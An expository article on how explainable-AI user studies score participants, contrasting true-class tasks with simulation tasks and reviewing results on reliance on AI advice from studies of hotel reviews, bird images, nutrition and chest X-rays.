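# Predicting the True Class and Choosing Recommendations: Two Ways User Studies Measure the Value of AI Explanations

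## The true class, the model's prediction and the participant's answer

Explainable AI research tries to show people why an AI model produced its output. Many of these models are classifiers, programs that assign a case, such as a photograph, an email or a patient's record, to one of a fixed set of classes. An explanation is whatever is shown with the classifier's output to account for it. To test whether an explanation helps people, researchers run user studies. They give participants a task, show the explanation only to some of them or only in some rounds, and compare the scores. The scores depend on what counts as a right answer, which differs between studies. Some studies reward participants for naming the case's true class, and others for guessing the model's prediction, even when that prediction is wrong.

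If a photograph shows a sparrow of species A, which has a striped chest, but the model fails to detect the stripes and outputs species B, the true class is A and the model's prediction is B. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) uses an error of this kind to introduce the system it tests.

### Kinds of explanation

An explanation of the output "B" could take several forms.

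- Highlighting marks the image regions or words that counted most towards the output, often as a heatmap laid over the input. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, count these "feature attributions" among the most common kinds.
- Similar examples are other cases that the model groups with this one. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, put four photographs of similar meals under a photograph of a plate of food.
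- Prototypes are small patches of training images that the model treats as typical of a class and compares with parts of the new image. One model that Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested in *HIVE* has ten for each of 200 bird species.
- A concept list gives the named features that the model did and did not detect, such as "striped chest" or "white throat". Bogani and colleagues' system computes its output from six of them.
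- A counterfactual describes a change to the input that would move the output to another class. In an example from *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019), the bird would look more like a Red Faced Cormorant if one region of the photograph resembled a region of a second photograph.
- Written reasons are sentences in which a language model gives grounds for its own answer.

All of these are accounts of how the model arrived at B, and such an account can itself be wrong. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) studied image classifiers that explain their predictions by parts or prototypes. When they isolated each explained region from the rest of the picture, accuracy on a standard set of bird photographs fell by 33 to 82 percentage points, depending on the classifier. The models had been using information that their explanations did not show. For someone who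 wants to know the species, the explanation therefore has to be true to the model and then also help them identify the bird.

### Two ways of being right

Let y be the true class, also called the ground truth, which is the correct label of the case. Let ŷ (read "y-hat") be the model's prediction, which is the label the model gives the case. Let h be the participant's answer. For the sparrow, y = A and ŷ = B.

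In a true-class task, participants name the correct label, and an answer succeeds when h = y. In a simulation task, participants predict the model's output, and an answer succeeds when h = ŷ. On the sparrow photograph the two tasks give opposite marks to the same answer:

| Participant's answer h | True-class task (y = A) | Simulation task (ŷ = B) |
|---|---|---|
| A | right | wrong |
| B | wrong | right |
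| C, some third species | wrong | wrong |

When the model is correct, ŷ = y and both tasks have the same correct answer, so these cases cannot distinguish knowledge of birds from knowledge of the model. Bogani and colleagues showed each participant ten sparrow photographs, eight of which the model classified correctly. A birdwatcher who named all ten correctly would also have matched the model on eight, without having learned anything about the model. Hase and Bansal (2020) guarded against this in *Evaluating Explainable AI* by balancing correct and incorrect model outputs in their simulation tests.

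A true-class task can either hide the model's prediction ŷ from participants or show it to them. If participants see the prediction and make the final decision, the prediction is AI advice. Bogani and colleagues used both arrangements. One group classified the sparrows unaided, a second saw the model's label, a third saw the label with the list of concepts, and a fourth could also correct the concepts and see the label update. They scored all four groups against the true species.

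Buçinca and colleagues used the same 24 food photographs in a simulation study and a decision study. In the simulation study, participants predicted whether the AI would decide that fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients on the plate. In the decision study, participants judged this themselves. Participants in the simulation study were told the true fat content, because the purpose was to measure how well they understood the AI, regardless of what they knew about nutrition. Participants in the decision study were not told the fat content, but those in the groups with AI support saw the AI's answer. Information given to participants in one study was thus what participants in the other had to work out, which is a clear sign that the studies measure different abilities. For two kinds of heatmap, Kim and colleagues asked each participant both which of four candidate classes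 was correct and which one the model had predicted.

Simulation has two forms, both from Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). In forward simulation, participants receive an input and an explanation and must reproduce the model's output "regardless of the true output". In a recent example by Baer and colleagues, 200 people looked at line charts overlaid with a heatmap and predicted whether a simulated AI would label each chart Class A or Class B. They had 20 practice rounds with feedback, then 20 test rounds without it. The data were artificial, so participants could not rely on knowledge of the world.

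In counterfactual simulation, the question concerns a changed input. Doshi-Velez and Kim had participants say what would have to change for the model to give some desired output, such as what to alter in the sparrow photograph to get A. Because open-ended answers are laborious to collect, Hase and Bansal had researchers make the change and participants predict the new output. The participant sees the original input x, the model's output ŷ for it, an explanation e of that output, and an altered input x′. The answer h′ is correct if it equals the model's output for x′. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies this set-up to language models that answer questions, first without e and then with it. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) applies a filter to written explanations, excluding any altered question to which the explanation implies no answer. The score is the share of the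 remaining questions on which people's predictions match the model's output.

Participants sometimes confuse the two questions. In *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023), people had to predict how a model would classify reviews, and the researchers warned them several times to imitate the model and not to apply their own criteria. A participant who ignores such a warning predicts the true class y, but the researchers score the answer against the model's prediction ŷ. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) reduced this problem by using a task that people find difficult, telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People are about 60% accurate on that task, compared with 88% to 90% for the two models in the study, so participants had few firm opinions of their own. Arora and colleagues also remarked that few studies at the time measured whether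 explanations help people predict the true class.

### Three uses of "recommendation"

The word "recommendation" blurs the distinction further, because it has three meanings in this literature.

A recommendation can mean an item suggested to a user, such as a film, a book or a recipe. In a recommendation task, participants use explanations to help them rate or choose items that a recommender system suggests. No label y exists for whether a particular person will like a particular film. The closest thing to a right answer is that person's own opinion after watching it.

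A recommendation can also be AI advice on a decision, as when a program recommends a treatment and a doctor decides. Here a correct answer exists independently of the program's output, and a study that scores decisions against that answer is a true-class task in which participants see the model's prediction, ŷ.

Finally, "recommendation" can mean a model output that participants have to guess, which makes the task simulation however the question is worded. Buçinca and colleagues use the word in the last two senses in one paper: participants in the decision study received an answer "recommended" by the AI, while those in the simulation study had to predict the AI's recommendations. The type of task depends on whether the researchers score the answer against the participant's later opinion, the true class y or the model's prediction ŷ.

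A well-known set of experiments shows why the wording alone is a poor guide. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, told participants that a machine learning system had studied a group of aliens. In one version the system had worked out which foods each alien preferred in various settings, in the other which drugs suited its symptoms. The screen listed a few observations about one alien and, under the heading "The Alien's Preferences", a set of rules. One rule printed in the longer technical report, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), reads "rainy and grumpy or calm → dairy or vegetables". Participants then did three tasks:

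- In the simulation task, they had to give a recommendation "that will satisfy the alien".
- The verification task supplied a recommendation and asked whether it would satisfy the alien.
- In the counterfactual task, one observation changed, and participants said whether the alien's satisfaction with the recommendation would change too.

Lage and colleagues tested how well people could work out what a model would do, although the tasks were presented as choices about food or drugs for aliens. As they point out, the food version resembles a customer looking over a product suggestion, and the drug version a doctor looking over a suggested treatment. But the aliens have no tastes beyond the rules, and the rules are the model. Lage and colleagues describe the simulation task as asking people to "predict the system's recommendation", and they scored the answers by what the rules imply. Their technical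 report describes the verification question in one place as whether the meal would satisfy the alien and in another as whether the system agrees with the meal. The two are equivalent in this experiment because the same rules determine both. Lage and colleagues write, "All 3 tasks are simulation-based", and the scoring is consistent with that description.

The experiment used aliens so that nobody could bring prior knowledge to the task, but this also meant there was no true class separate from the model's output. Of 900 recruits, 367 met the criteria for inclusion. Adding newly defined concepts to the rules lengthened response times by about 20 seconds, and making the rules longer added about 10. No type of complexity had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. These findings show how easily people can read and apply a set of rules. Without a separate true class, the experiment could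 not test whether such rules would help anyone choose a better meal or a better drug.

### Experts, lay people and nobody

Doshi-Velez and Kim also sorted evaluations into three levels, a scheme that Baer and colleagues still use in 2026. In application-grounded evaluation, the system's intended users do the real task or part of it, for example doctors making diagnoses. In human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers compute some property of the explanation, such as how few features it uses, and treat that as a stand-in for quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim call these computed tests "proxy tasks", but Buçinca and colleagues use the same phrase for simulation by human participants.

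Doshi-Velez and Kim list forward and counterfactual simulation among their human-grounded tests. True-class tasks can be either application-grounded or human-grounded, the two levels that involve people. Doctors diagnosing real patients are at the application-grounded level, whereas Bogani and colleagues' task, in which online participants sorted ten photographs into two sparrow species, fits the human-grounded one. Buçinca and colleagues place their food decisions at the application-grounded level because ordinary people are the intended users of a nutrition aid. Recommendation tasks are similar, since someone picking a film to watch is already the real user. How close a study comes to real use therefore depends on who answers and what the consequences are, as well as on whether answers are scored against the true class.

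Most papers that propose explanations do not test them with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to collect 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 had phrases in the title or abstract that suggested testing with people. The researchers read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the whole collection, reported a human evaluation.

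That percentage is better read as a lower bound. The search looked for words like "user" or "human" next to words like "test", "evaluation" or "interview", but not "study", so it would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold undercount would bring the share to just 7%. They also cite an earlier survey by Nauta and colleagues, which found that one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences had tested its method with users. One in five is probably the better estimate for work at such conferences.

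Of the 128 papers that involved people, 13 did not report the number of participants. In many of the papers, participants were only asked for an opinion, with questions like "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?" Their answers cannot be compared with the true class y or the model's prediction ŷ, so they cannot show that the explanation helped anyone identify the bird or predict the model's output.

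## Naming the true class when the model's answer is hidden

A participant who sees the model's label can do well by copying it. Researchers can prevent this by showing the case and the explanation but not the label. For the sparrow photograph, participants might see a heatmap over the bird's chest and name the species without learning that the model chose B. The explanation can then help only by providing evidence about the case, for instance by drawing attention to a part of the picture that distinguishes the two species.

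Arora and colleagues name two studies, both from the same research group, that score explanations against the true class. They are *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2019) and *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020). Participants in both had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones.

### Building the test

The cases should be hard for people and easier for the model, since otherwise the explanation has little to add. Lai and colleagues separate tasks in which a model emulates human judgement, such as recognising objects, from tasks in which it discovers patterns that people miss, and put detecting deception in the second group. Researchers also need a source for the true class other than the model. This is easy for fake reviews, because researchers paid people to write them, but harder in medicine. He, Li and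 colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, had novices judge lung nodules on CT scans. They counted a nodule as malignant only if tissue examination after surgery confirmed it, and as benign only if it had not changed significantly over three years.

A stricter design adds a group that sees an uninformative explanation to the baseline group that sees none, because highlights of any kind may make people look more carefully. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) has a control condition for this purpose, though its participants predicted a classifier's output rather than the true class.

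Prior knowledge can hide or mimic an effect. Random assignment spreads it evenly on average, and unfamiliar material reduces it. Researchers can also measure it. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, prepared three questions on each of a set of nutrition facts: one before any help, one with help and one afterwards. They expressed improvement as a share of the room a person had left. If p is the share correct at first and q the share correct later, the normalised change is

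- (q − p) / (1 − p) when q is higher than p,
- (q − p) / p when q is lower, and
- 0 when they are equal.

Someone who goes from 50% to 75% scores 0.5, having closed half the gap to a perfect result.

Paying participants for accuracy gives them a reason to try to name the true class. Lai and Tan paid a dollar for 20 reviews and two cents more for each correct answer. The effect of the explanation is the difference in accuracy between participants who see it and those who don't.

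### The hotel review study

Lai and Tan used 800 genuine reviews from the travel site TripAdvisor and 800 fake ones by online workers who had imagined their stay. The reviews covered 20 hotels in Chicago. Their model was a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier that adds up a learned weight for each word. They trained it on 80% of the reviews, and it classified 87% of the remaining 320 correctly. Each condition had 80 participants, who each judged 20 of the 320 reviews after three practice reviews with the correct answers.

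| Shown with the review | Model's label | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | hidden | 51.1% |
| Ten most heavily weighted words, in one colour | hidden | slightly higher, significant |
| The same ten words, shaded by weight (heatmap) | hidden | slightly higher, significant |
| Two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | hidden | no significant gain |
| Label only | shown | 61.9% |
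| Label and similar reviews | shown | 69.7% |
| Label and heatmap | shown | 72.5% |
| Label and the statement that the model is about 87% accurate | shown | 74.6% |

Unaided participants did no better than chance. Explanations alone helped a little, but even the heatmap group did significantly worse than people who saw only the label. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), a later reanalysis, concluded that all three explanations it examined for this task reliably improved decisions.

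The larger gains in the lower half of the table are harder to attribute to the content of the explanations. Always accepting the label would have given a score of 87%, so anything that made people accept it more often also made them more accurate. In a ninth condition, participants saw the label with randomly highlighted words. They followed the label 73.4% of the time, significantly more often than participants who saw the label alone, compared with 78.7% for those who saw the real heatmap. People who were falsely told that the model was right only 50% of the time were still more accurate than people who were told nothing about its accuracy.

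Deference to the model's label cannot explain the small gain from highlighting, because the label was hidden. Lai and Tan attributed the gain to the three practice reviews. One of these was fake and full of highlighted instances of "my", and a participant reported looking for the same pattern in later reviews. If they are right, the highlights were of little use until participants had seen the correct answers to a few reviews and learned what the marked words meant. The highlights may also have made participants read more closely. Random highlights without the label would have tested this, but Lai and Tan used random highlights only alongside the label.

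### Lessons drawn from the model

If a few practice reviews produced most of the improvement, a proper tutorial should produce more. Lai and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 480 participants each, and registered their hypotheses in advance. In the first, people took a short tutorial and then judged 20 reviews as genuine or fake without help. Some read guidelines paraphrased from earlier papers on the patterns models find. According to these guidelines, fake reviews focus on things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a vacation, while genuine ones describe its space in concrete words like "small" and "bathroom". Other participants worked through ten example reviews, guessing first and then seeing the true label, the model's label and the ten most important words, with words associated with genuine reviews in green and those associated with fake ones in red. Another group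 got both guidelines and examples.

Participants' accuracy after the tutorials was around 60%, compared with 86.3% for the model. Only two tutorials, the guidelines and a set of randomly chosen examples, led to statistically significantly higher accuracy than no training. Two algorithms for choosing more instructive examples did no better than random choice. About 90% of participants who had both guidelines and examples called the training useful, yet their accuracy was not significantly above that of people with no training.

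Interviews with 16 students suggest why the gains were small. Of the 12 who saw selected examples, seven memorised words or matched patterns, and all 12 were puzzled about why highlighted words such as "Chicago" indicated a genuine or a fake review. According to the researchers, people who invent a stay tend to name the city because they have no particular places to mention. A reader who understands this could apply it to reviews of New York hotels, unlike one who has only memorised "Chicago". Every test review was of a Chicago hotel, so both readers would get the same credit in the accuracy figures.

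The third experiment compared explanations from BERT, a neural language model that classified 90.9% of the test reviews correctly, with explanations from a support vector machine that classified 86.3% correctly. People were more accurate with the support vector machine's highlights than with either of two kinds of highlight from BERT, with or without a tutorial. When the label is hidden, a more accurate model helps participants only if its explanations present what it has learned in a form they can use.

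### Practice with explanations, test without them

In the teaching version of the task, participants see explanations during practice and then name the true class of new cases without help, so any advantage at test must come from what they remember.

In *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018) taught online workers to recognise five butterfly species, three conditions of the retina or three handwritten Chinese characters. Learners classified 20 teaching images, then 20 test images without feedback. After each teaching image, all learners saw the correct class, and some also saw a heatmap of the regions that a neural network associated with that class. About 40 people took part for each combination of material and teaching method.

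| Average test accuracy | Random images, class only | Random images, class and heatmap | Selected images, class only | Selected images, class and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies | 65.20% | 67.31% | 65.00% | 68.33% |
| Retinal scans | 51.05% | 62.58% | 64.63% | 72.38% |
| Chinese characters | 47.05% | 58.90% | 51.91% | 46.35% |

The first two columns best isolate the heatmap's effect, because the images were chosen the same way in both. The heatmap added nearly 12 points for the retinal scans and the characters, and about 2 for the butterflies, which chance could easily produce in groups of this size. The last two columns combine two changes, because Mac Aodha and colleagues also changed the rule for selecting images when they added explanations. That rule failed on the Chinese characters, where it put a very untypical example fourth. After they rebuilt the selection using human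 judgements of similarity, learners with heatmaps reached 65.44%, against 53.06% for selected images without them.

The teaching experiment in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* used pairs of bird species labelled "Alpha" and "Bravo", so that knowing bird names would not help. The participants were 26 graduate students in machine learning. In each session, a participant practised on nine photographs and then classified five from memory. After a wrong answer in practice, one group saw a counterfactual explanation contrasting the two species, a second saw an ordinary heatmap, and a third was told only that the answer was wrong. Average accuracy was 78.77% with counterfactual explanations, 74.29% with heatmaps and 71.09% with no explanation.

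This is weak evidence. The advantage over no explanation reached a confidence level of 87%, short of the customary 95%, and the advantage over the heatmap reached only 51%. In a follow-up, nine people who knew no machine learning scored 72.4% with counterfactuals and 61.7% without. The difference was in the same direction, but the sample was very small.

Later studies tied the result more closely to the marked regions. A learner who sees a whole bird with one region marked may pick up the difference from another part of the photograph, so *SCOUT* (2020) darkened everything outside the highlighted regions. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) added a "Don't know" option and a control group whose explanations came from random images. These changes also make practice less like the way people normally look at photographs.

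In Gajos and Mamykina's nutrition experiments, explanations helped people learn when the model's recommendation was hidden, but not significantly when it was shown. Participants chose which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat. Those who saw an explanation without a recommendation ("Avocados are a significant source of fat") immediately made better choices than a baseline group told only whether they had been right (a normalised change of 0.422 against 0.158). They also did better on a later, unaided question about the same fact (0.342 against 0.138). Both results replicated. When a recommendation came with the explanation, people again made better choices immediately but did not learn significantly more than the baseline group (0.206 against 0.189). They also learned no more when they first committed to an answer of their own.

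Gajos and Mamykina think that people who have to reach the answer themselves process the explanation more deeply. They acknowledge that the screen layout may also have contributed, because green arrows pointed to the explanation in one design and to the recommended answer in the others. People who enjoy mental effort also learned more from explanations alone than people who do not.

More recent work finds that people can learn even when they see the model's answer during practice. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), 628 participants chose exercises for people. Their independent skill improved more when explanations contrasted the AI's choice with the one a person would probably make than when explanations only justified the AI's choice.

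Two preregistered experiments by He and colleagues tested medical trainees at a Chinese hospital. In the first, 336 trainees attended a 25-minute workshop on ten lung scans. Half of them saw each scan with a contour around the nodule, the AI's estimate of the probability of cancer, and measured features such as volume and density. Among trainees who then diagnosed 30 new scans unaided, average accuracy was 71.0% for those whose workshop included AI and 67.8% for the others. In the second experiment, with 240 trainees, one group diagnosed 15 scans with the AI's full help and then 15 more without it. On the second 15, this group scored 87.7%, compared with 77.8% for trainees who had worked unaided throughout.

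It is less clear how much of this learning came from explanation. A third group in the second experiment had a workshop that showed the contour and the probability but left out the measured features, and reached 82.4% accuracy. He and colleagues describe the benefit of this workshop as smaller than that of the full workshop in the first experiment. The benefit in accuracy was larger, 4.7 points against 3.2, though the scores come from different scans and different people. Neither experiment directly compared workshops with and without the features, so the features' separate contribution is unknown. The contour is also a kind of explanation, and no group learned from the probabilities without it.

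People may need feedback on the true class to learn from explanations. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed experiments in which people received AI advice. Explanations were associated with better joint performance when participants also got feedback, and with worse joint performance when they did not. These are comparisons across studies, and the paper calls for experiments that directly vary the opportunity to learn.

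### Colours that give the label away

Hiding the label does not help if participants can read it off the explanation. Lai and Tan therefore marked important words in shades of a single colour. In their second experiment, Lai and colleagues gave everyone the same tutorial and compared this method with red and green highlights. Participants with only the tutorial were about 60% accurate. Single-colour highlights made no significant difference, whereas red and green ones raised accuracy to about 70%. Also showing the model's label, or adding a statement of its accuracy, did not significantly improve participants' accuracy further.

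One reading is that the colours were useful evidence of which way each word pointed, and people weighed that evidence against the rest of the review. The other is that people counted colours. The model's output is a weighted sum over words, so if most of a review's ten most heavily weighted words are red, the model has probably labelled it fake. If participants took the majority colour as their answer on two reviews in five, that colour always matched the model's label, and they otherwise performed as they did without help, their accuracy would be about 70%. The experiment found the same average, so it fits either reading.

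Reviews that the model gets wrong would help to identify people who only count colours, because those people will make the model's mistakes. Across the four conditions with red and green highlights, three of which also showed the label, 26 of 320 people outscored the model on the 20 reviews they were given. These participants evidently did more than copy the model's answers, though a few lucky guesses against the model could have been enough to outscore it.

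Colour is only the most visible form of the problem. *Don't be fooled* (2023) examines methods that compute an explanation for one particular class. Such a method can leave out features that support other classes, which makes the chosen class look more certain than it is. If researchers give the method the true label, the features it selects can predict that label better than the full set does. This would be a serious flaw in a true-class task, because participants could outperform the model using explanations that no working system could produce, since it would not know the true class. Mac Aodha and colleagues computed their heatmaps for the true class, but this did no harm because learners saw the class anyway during practice and had no heatmaps at test.

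Several designs limit how much an explanation reveals about the model's answer. The similar reviews in Lai and Tan's study always included one of each class, so they did not reveal the model's choice. Kim and colleagues showed explanations for four candidate classes without marking the one the model had predicted. Withdrawing explanations at test prevents leakage most thoroughly, and Arora and colleagues did this in their simulation study for that reason. Highlighting words in a single colour is simpler, but it hides the direction of each word's influence, which may be the most useful information in the explanation. If participants can recover the label from an explanation, it is safest to treat the explanation as AI advice and compare it with showing only the label.

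### Helpful explanations that do not describe the model

The "Meal Assistant" in Gajos and Mamykina's experiments was a simulation that always gave the correct answer. No model had inferred that avocados contain fat, so the sentence about avocados could not accurately describe a model's reasoning. It still improved people's choices, and they remembered the fact later, so it was a successful explanation by the standard of a true-class task.

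A simulation task can expose this kind of mismatch. Baer and colleagues varied how often their heatmaps correctly showed what the simulated AI had used. During practice, only the group with fully correct heatmaps became better than chance at predicting the AI's answers, doing so by the seventh trial. The performance of the group whose heatmaps were 85% correct was indistinguishable from guessing.

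The hidden-label task therefore measures how useful an explanation is as information about the case. For a nutrition aid that may be enough, and a fact from a textbook would work as well as one extracted from a model. But the task does not test whether the explanation shows how the model reached its answer, which matters when people later rely on the model. Suppose a bird classifier recognises a species by the reeds in the background, but its explanation points to the striped chest. Learners who study the explanation may become good at identifying the bird without learning that the classifier will fail when the same bird sits on a fence.

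## Naming the true class when the model's answer is shown as advice

In the other version of the true-class task, participants see the model's answer as advice before they decide, much as a doctor or a loan officer would. To measure what the explanation adds, researchers have to compare people who see the advice with an explanation to people who see the same advice without one. If they used unaided people as the comparison group, they would attribute the effect of the advice to the explanation.

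Over-reliance means accepting advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Many researchers hope for complementary performance, in which a person and a model together are more accurate than either alone. Lai and Tan's best group did not achieve this, because it was less accurate than the model alone.

### How acceptance becomes accuracy

Suppose there are only two classes. Let a be the model's accuracy, A1 the share of right advice that participants accept, and A0 the share of wrong advice that they accept. Participants can be correct by accepting right advice, which happens in a·A1 of all cases. They can also be correct by rejecting wrong advice, which happens in (1 − a)(1 − A0) of cases and leaves only the true class to choose. Therefore

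accuracy = a·A1 + (1 − a)(1 − A0).

Now suppose an explanation makes people more willing to accept advice of any kind, so that A1 and A0 both rise by d. The first term grows by a·d and the second shrinks by (1 − a)·d. Accuracy changes by

a·d − (1 − a)·d = d(2a − 1).

For example, if participants at first accept 80% of correct advice and 50% of wrong advice, and accept 90% and 60% with the explanation, then d = 0.10.

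| Model accuracy a | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 74% | 80% | +6 points |
| 0.5 | 65% | 65% | 0 |
| 0.3 | 59% | 55% | −4 points |

The gap between A1 and A0 stays at 30 points in every row, so participants get no better at telling right advice from wrong. A study with an accurate model can therefore find that an explanation improves decisions when it only made people more likely to follow the advice. Reporting A1 and A0 separately would show when this has happened.

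With more than two classes, someone who rejects wrong advice may still pick another wrong answer. If r is the share of rejected wrong advice that participants replace with the true class, the second term becomes (1 − a)(1 − A0)·r. Raising the acceptance rates for correct and wrong advice by d then changes accuracy by d(a − (1 − a)r). With a = 0.5 and r = 0.5, raising both rates by 10 points adds 2.5 points to accuracy, compared with no change when there are two classes.

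The formula also implies that participants are more accurate than the model only if they catch more errors than they introduce by overturning right answers, that is, if (1 − a)(1 − A0) is larger than a(1 − A1). They must reject wrong advice at more than four times the rate at which they reject right advice if the model is 80% accurate, and at more than nineteen times that rate if it is 95% accurate.

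### Models about as accurate as the participants

By 2021 several studies had found that explanations make people who receive AI advice more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed eight such results and found that the models had been much more accurate than the unaided participants. In one task, predicting people's incomes, unaided participants were 65% accurate, the model 75% and the two together 73%. None of the eight results showed complementary performance, in which the person and model together are more accurate than either alone. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose test cases on which their models were about as accurate as people.

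The researchers recruited 1,626 online workers, with about 100 in each condition. In two of the three tasks, participants judged whether each of 50 reviews was positive or negative. One task used beer reviews and the other used book reviews. The model was right on 84% of the reviews in each task, while unaided people in pilot studies had scored 87% on beer and 85% on books. The third task consisted of 20 questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), on which the model scored 65% and people 67%. Participants learned after each answer whether it was correct, and the review tasks offered bonuses that they could not earn by just copying the model.

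The baseline group saw the advice with the model's confidence in it, and other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words that supported the predicted class, or words that supported each of the two classes. For the LSAT, the researchers wrote short justifications based on a preparation book, because they found no automated method that produced reasonable ones.

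All the groups with advice achieved complementary performance, including the baseline groups, which saw only the model's advice and confidence. On beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone, 89% in the baseline group, and 88% with highlights for the predicted class. The difference between the last two was not significant. The other two tasks gave the same result. Guo, Ustun and Hullman later reanalyzed the review tasks in *Explanations are a Means to an End* and estimated that the effects of the different explanations ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1.

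The averages hide a change in behaviour. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the predicted answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the beer reviews, these effects cancelled out. Because the model was right 84% of the time, acceptance of wrong advice must have risen about five times as much as acceptance of right advice, so people became worse at telling the two apart. On book reviews, however, the explanation improved accuracy on the model's errors by 5%, possibly because most people could spot those errors unaided.

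Bansal and colleagues also tried an adaptive explanation, which gave reasons for the second-best answer only when the model's confidence was low. People agreed less with low-confidence advice, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. They still had to notice the errors the model made with high confidence, and after rejecting advice they had to find the answer themselves. Few people seem to have used the explanations to check the model's reasoning. In a sample of written comments, 138 people said they had used the explanation, but only 17 said they had used it for this.

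Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, left out the confidence scores and used models that were more accurate than the participants. Their 300 online participants each read descriptions of 50 people. Half judged from census data whether a person's income was high or low, and half judged whether a defendant had reoffended within two years. The models were right on about 84% of the income cases and 69% of the reoffending cases. In each half, 50 participants had no AI, 50 saw a prediction, and 50 saw the prediction with a short rule giving the facts sufficient to produce it.

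On the income task, both groups with AI were significantly more accurate than the group without it, but did not differ significantly from each other. On the reoffending task, no group differed significantly from any other. The rules did not measurably change how often people followed the advice or how well they distinguished right advice from wrong. Of the 200 people with AI, 14 scored higher than the AI did. Ten of them had no explanation and four had one. Alufaisan and colleagues note that if they had left out the group that saw only predictions, they could have concluded that explanations improve decisions. They chose their sample size to detect medium-sized effects, so they could have missed a gain of a few points.

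### Accepting or rejecting an image label

In the experiments reported in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), participants saw a photograph with a classifier's label and confidence, and said whether the label was right. Because they did not have to supply the correct label, the two-class formula applies however many classes the classifier has.

The 320 lay participants each answered 30 scored questions about either everyday images from 1,000 categories or images of 120 dog breeds. Some saw a heatmap made by either GradCAM or extremal perturbation. Others saw the three most similar training images from the class the model had predicted. To control for the content of the heatmaps, another group saw heatmaps from a separate program that marks the most conspicuous object in a picture without using the classifier.

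| Shown with the label and confidence | Everyday images | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal perturbation heatmap | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Heatmap of the conspicuous object | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three similar images | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On everyday images, people shown similar images did significantly better than those shown GradCAM or the conspicuous-object heatmap. The three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly, so heatmaps computed from the classifier helped no more than those computed without it. On dog breeds, similar images and extremal perturbation made people significantly less accurate than no explanation did.

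These figures depend on the mix of images. The classifier was wrong on two thirds of the images, and half of those it got wrong were "adversarial" pictures that the researchers had altered slightly to fool it. At a = 1/3, accepting 10 points more of both the correct and the incorrect labels lowers accuracy by 3.3 points. Nguyen and colleagues found that people with explanations tended to accept more labels, except in the group with the conspicuous-object heatmap.

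They also recalculated the results for unaltered photographs, weighting each kind of image by how often it occurs in the full collection, where the classifier is usually right. On dog breeds, the group with similar images scored highest, at 82.88%. A simple program that accepted every label above a certain confidence level scored 81.14%, and people with only the confidence score, or with a heatmap, scored lower than the program. The group with similar images had been one of the two worst when most labels were wrong. A general rise in acceptance of the classifier's labels would produce this reversal, although similar images may also have helped people recognise some errors.

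On everyday photographs weighted in this way, people scored 84.79% with only the confidence score and up to 88.77% with a heatmap, compared with 80.79% for the program alone. Heatmaps may therefore help somewhat when people already know what the objects look like. Eleven machine learning researchers also did the everyday-image task. The six with similar images averaged 76.67% and the five with GradCAM averaged 68.00%, but these groups are too small to provide much evidence about experts in general.

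### Doctors reading chest X-rays

In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 doctors and medical students each examined 80 chest X-rays. They were trained to read such images but were not specialist radiologists. For each image, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant said whether it was not present, maybe present or definitely present. The researchers selected the images so that the AI was right on 70% of them. Each participant saw 20 images with no explanation, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation in the style of a radiology report, and 20 with both.

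Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions, so it did not show that people with only written explanations over-relied on the AI. When the advice was wrong, they were 7.3 points less accurate than people with both written explanations and heatmaps, and 6.2 points less accurate than people with heatmaps alone. They agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. If that 3.5-point difference had been the same for right and wrong advice, it would have changed overall accuracy by only 1.4 points at a = 0.7.

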